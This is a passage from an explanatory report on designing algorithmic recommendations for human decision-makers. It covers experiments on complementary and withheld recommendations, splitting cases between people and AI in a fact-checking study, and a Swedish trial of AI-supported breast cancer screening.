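The second term is zero whenever the person ignores the recommendation or would have made the same decision anyway. The designer should therefore choose the recommendation that works best in the cases where it will change the decision, even if another recommendation would be better on average across all cases.

McLaughlin and Spiess tested this in an online experiment in which 1,083 people each decided whether to hire 25 invented applicants. Participants saw which job the applicant wanted, while the algorithm used only the applicant's personality type, labelled A to E. Everyone also saw a chart showing which combinations of job and type were good. All the engineering applicants were good, as were 60 per cent of the sales applicants and 40 per cent of the communications applicants.

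Three of the five applicants of type E were good, so an algorithm deciding alone should hire all five. But two of the good ones were engineers, whom participants had every reason to hire anyway. Only one of the other three was good, so advising against hiring type E applicants is more useful. The complementary algorithm does this. It is designed on the assumption that people follow its advice only when they are unsure, which here means for sales and communications applicants.

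Two other algorithms sometimes made no recommendation, leaving participants to use what they knew about the job.

| Algorithm | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 69.5% |
| Standard (best if always followed) | 76.2% |
| Standard, with some recommendations withheld | 78.8% |
| Complementary, with some recommendations withheld | 80.1% |
| Complementary | 81.6% |

The best algorithm deciding alone would have been right 76 per cent of the time, so the complementary algorithm produced a joint gain of more than 5 percentage points. If participants had followed it in every case, they would have been right only 72 per cent of the time. It worked because they overrode it for many of the engineers. They overrode it more often than the standard algorithm, in 25.6 per cent of cases compared with 19.7 per cent.

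McLaughlin and Spiess knew exactly what participants could see and when they would be certain. An employer seldom knows this about its managers, but it may have records of decisions they made without an algorithm. McLaughlin and Spiess propose a rule based on the mistakes in these records. If rejecting a good applicant is as bad as hiring a bad one, the simplest version recommends hiring a type of applicant when more than half of those the managers rejected were good, and rejecting a type when more than half of those they hired were bad.

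This rule should do no harm on average if people are at least as likely to follow a recommendation when they would otherwise be wrong as when they would be right, and if their own decisions don't get worse. An employer that trusts its managers to be more selective about which recommendations they follow can make recommendations more often. But to derive the complementary algorithm from the experiment's records, it would have to assume that people are about four times as likely to comply when they would otherwise be wrong as when they would be right. It cannot test that assumption with records of unaided decisions. The rule also requires outcomes for rejected applicants, which employers usually don't observe (the selective labels problem).

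Testing several algorithms on randomly chosen groups provides direct evidence of whether people follow the recommendations. McLaughlin and Spiess used their experiment to pick the recommendation that had worked best for each personality type. This produced the standard algorithm with some recommendations withheld, which had scored 78.8 per cent, less than the complementary algorithm. The method would have found the best combination if people responded to each recommendation independently of the others. Chance aside, it probably failed because people's response to a recommendation depends on what the algorithm recommends in other cases.

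### When a recommendation changes what people want

So far we have assumed that people follow a recommendation because they think it is probably right. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models people who also treat the recommendation as a default and are reluctant to depart from it. For example, a judge may hesitate to release someone with a high risk score, and a doctor may fear the consequences of ignoring a recommended procedure.

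Suppose a medical test costs 10 and missing a disease does harm equal to 100. The doctor should order the test if the chance of disease is above 10 per cent. Suppose also that an algorithm recommends the test, and a doctor who rejects the recommendation and misses the disease suffers a further 150 in blame. The doctor's threshold falls to 10/250, or 4 per cent. A doctor who thinks the risk is 7 per cent, even after taking the recommendation into account, will order the test, even though it costs 10 and skipping it would cause an expected harm of only 7.

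In this model, people rely on recommendations too much, even if they estimate the risk correctly. McLaughlin and Spiess show that withholding some recommendations can improve decisions. In the example, blame distorts the decision only when the doctor puts the risk between 4 and 10 per cent. The hospital might therefore withhold recommendations for the kinds of patients whose risk doctors often put in this range, and keep recommendations where doctors would otherwise overlook a serious risk.

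Albright's evidence from Kentucky supports the premise, since recommendations changed bail decisions even when judges already knew the risk level. But those recommendations favoured release. If judges were jailing too many people for fear of blame, the recommendations may have offset that distortion with an opposite one, and withholding them would have removed the correction.

People may also infer something from the lack of a recommendation. Virginia's judges seem to have treated it as a warning. But McLaughlin and Spiess cite a 2023 study by Noti and Chen in which people relied more on advice when the algorithm gave it only some of the time.

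### Dividing the cases

An organisation can also let the machine decide some cases and people decide the rest. The 2024 review found three experiments that divided a task between people and AI in advance. The pairs did 0.22 standard deviations better than the better of the person or the AI alone, but so few results are weak evidence. In the 2026 update, studies with some division of labour also reported better results than those without, although the studies may have differed in other ways.

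Nikhil Agarwal and Alex Moehring had already concluded from their radiology experiment that most cases should go to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone. With the economist Alexander Wolitzky, they then developed a general method for choosing the split. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, point out that there are far too many possible designs to test them all. Their method predicts the accuracy of any design from two pieces of information:

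- how often the AI makes each prediction
- V(x), the share of cases that people get right when they see a prediction of x

The predictions must be calibrated, so that a statement with a prediction of 70 per cent is true 70 per cent of the time. A machine deciding alone then picks the likelier answer and is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. The machine should decide if

max(x, 1 − x) > V(x)

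In a fact-checking experiment, people who saw a prediction of about 81 per cent were right about 79 per cent of the time, so the machine should decide those cases. When the prediction was 50 per cent, people were right 62 per cent of the time, while the machine would have done no better than chance.

V also determines how much information to show people in the cases they decide. Suppose half of these cases have a prediction of 40 per cent and half 60 per cent. Showing each prediction gives an average accuracy halfway between V(0.4) and V(0.6), while showing only the average prediction gives V(0.5). If V is U-shaped, exact predictions are always at least as good as vaguer ones. If confident predictions made people much lazier, V could dip at the ends and a vaguer signal might work better. An employer might prefer a deliberately weaker AI for the same reason.

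Agarwal and colleagues estimated V from 1,501 participants, who each judged whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true. Participants could search the internet and saw a prediction from GPT-4o, a leading language model at the time of the experiment in 2024. The graph was roughly U-shaped, and people did worse than the machine whenever the prediction was below 33 per cent or above 69 per cent. Agarwal and colleagues used these results to predict the accuracy of five designs, then tested the designs on new participants.

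| Design | Predicted accuracy | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Machine decides confident cases, people decide the rest with predictions | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| Machine decides confident cases, people decide the rest without predictions | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People decide everything with exact predictions | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything with a three-level prediction | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide everything without predictions | 67.3% | 68.9% |

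The machine alone would have been right 73.3 per cent of the time, so dividing the cases between people and the machine produced a gain of 1.6 percentage points. Almost all of the gain came from the division, since showing people the predictions in their share of the cases made no clear difference. If the law requires a person to make every decision, showing predictions helps, and grouping them into three levels works about as well as giving exact figures.

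The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the prediction they see, which was not quite true. When people saw no prediction, they did better than expected, probably because statements that were easy for the AI were often easy for them too. The error was small here but could be larger where people and the algorithm use much of the same information.

Participants failed to use the AI well mostly because they overrated their own evidence. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting the weight people gave the AI would add only 0.1. But the radiologists gave the AI too little weight. Telling participants the right answer after every statement did little to improve their accuracy, so feedback may help less than Berger and colleagues' findings suggest, at least over a few dozen cases.

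People have less to add when the AI is more accurate. In the August 2026 version of their paper, Agarwal and colleagues repeat the calculation for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, with access to web search. Sol alone was right 86.4 per cent of the time. The best division of the statements between people and Sol would still give people 13.9 per cent of them, compared with 45.5 per cent when the AI was GPT-4o, but would raise accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points. If people saw Sol's predictions and decided everything themselves, accuracy would fall to 83 per cent. These estimates assume that people would respond to Sol's predictions as they did to GPT-4o's.

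### Sorting scans for breast cancer

A large Swedish trial of breast cancer screening used AI both to allocate radiologists' time and to help them read scans. Two radiologists normally read each scan. In the trial, according to Lund University, the AI gave each scan a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and it marked suspicious areas for them to check. Radiologists still made the decision in every case, so the AI never cleared a woman by itself.

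The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this system or to two radiologists without AI. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the full results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Radiologists with AI found 80.5 per cent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 per cent without it. In each group, 1.5 per cent of women without cancer had a false alarm, according to epocrates, a medical reference service. Radiologists with AI also had 44 per cent fewer scans to read in a 2023 interim analysis, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026).

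Doctors later diagnosed some cancers that screening had not found. There were 1.55 of these per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, according to HealthDay (2026), a difference that could be due to chance. Together with the detection rates, these figures imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. Screening with AI therefore found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only 0.2 fewer were diagnosed afterwards. Most of the extra cancers would probably not have been diagnosed before the next screening. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm.

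In the trial, radiologists did better with the AI than without it and spent much less time. No group relied on the AI alone, so the trial doesn't show whether radiologists and the AI together did better than the AI would have by itself. It also can't separate the effect of sorting the scans from the effect of marking them.

Courts and employers could not expect the same result, for several reasons:

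- Cancer is rare, and the AI can identify many scans as very low risk. Virginia's risk score, by contrast, ranked offenders little better than chance.
- A missed cancer usually shows itself eventually, so a hospital can discover the AI's mistakes. Courts and employers face the selective labels problem.
- The scan contains most of what the radiologist needs, and everyone wants to find dangerous cancers. Judges and managers have more private information and more varied aims.
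- Screening already used two readers, so the hospital could save time by removing one. A bail hearing usually has only one judge.

Job applicants, unlike tumours, may also adapt to the algorithm.

### If users change their behaviour

Each design depends on different knowledge about users, and can fail if they start to behave differently.

| Design | What the designer needs to know | What could go wrong |
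|---|---|---|
| Standard recommendations | Which action usually turns out best | People reject good recommendations or follow bad ones |
| Complementary recommendations | When people are unsure and will comply | People start complying even when they know better |
| Withheld recommendations | Where people decide well alone, and how costly they find it to depart from a recommendation | People read a meaning into the lack of a recommendation |
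| Divided cases | How accurate people are at each level of prediction | People put less effort into their share of the cases |

Complementary recommendations are the most vulnerable to misunderstanding. In McLaughlin and Spiess's experiment they produced the best decisions, but people who followed them every time would have done worse than the standard algorithm alone. A new manager who assumes that the algorithm is always right would reject good engineers. Participants had read an explanation of how their algorithm worked, and the benefits were clear only among those who answered every comprehension question correctly.

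Dividing the cases carries less risk of this kind. If people in the fact-checking experiment had started copying the AI, accuracy would have fallen from 74.9 per cent to the AI's own 73.3 per cent. The greater danger is that the machine gets worse at the cases it decides alone. For example, a bank's fraud predictions may become less accurate as criminals change their methods. The bank can recalibrate them only if it keeps learning which payments were fraudulent, and it learns little about payments that the machine refuses automatically.

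Agarwal and colleagues also considered exaggerating the AI's confidence, because people tend to respond too little to its predictions. They warn that the benefit might fade once people noticed. Staff would then have good reason to distrust the predictions.

Designers therefore need to keep checking how people respond. McLaughlin and Spiess expect the best algorithms to come from repeated experiments that vary the recommendations and adapt them to the results. Such experiments are easier in fact-checking, where every answer has a known label, than in bail decisions, where many outcomes are missing.
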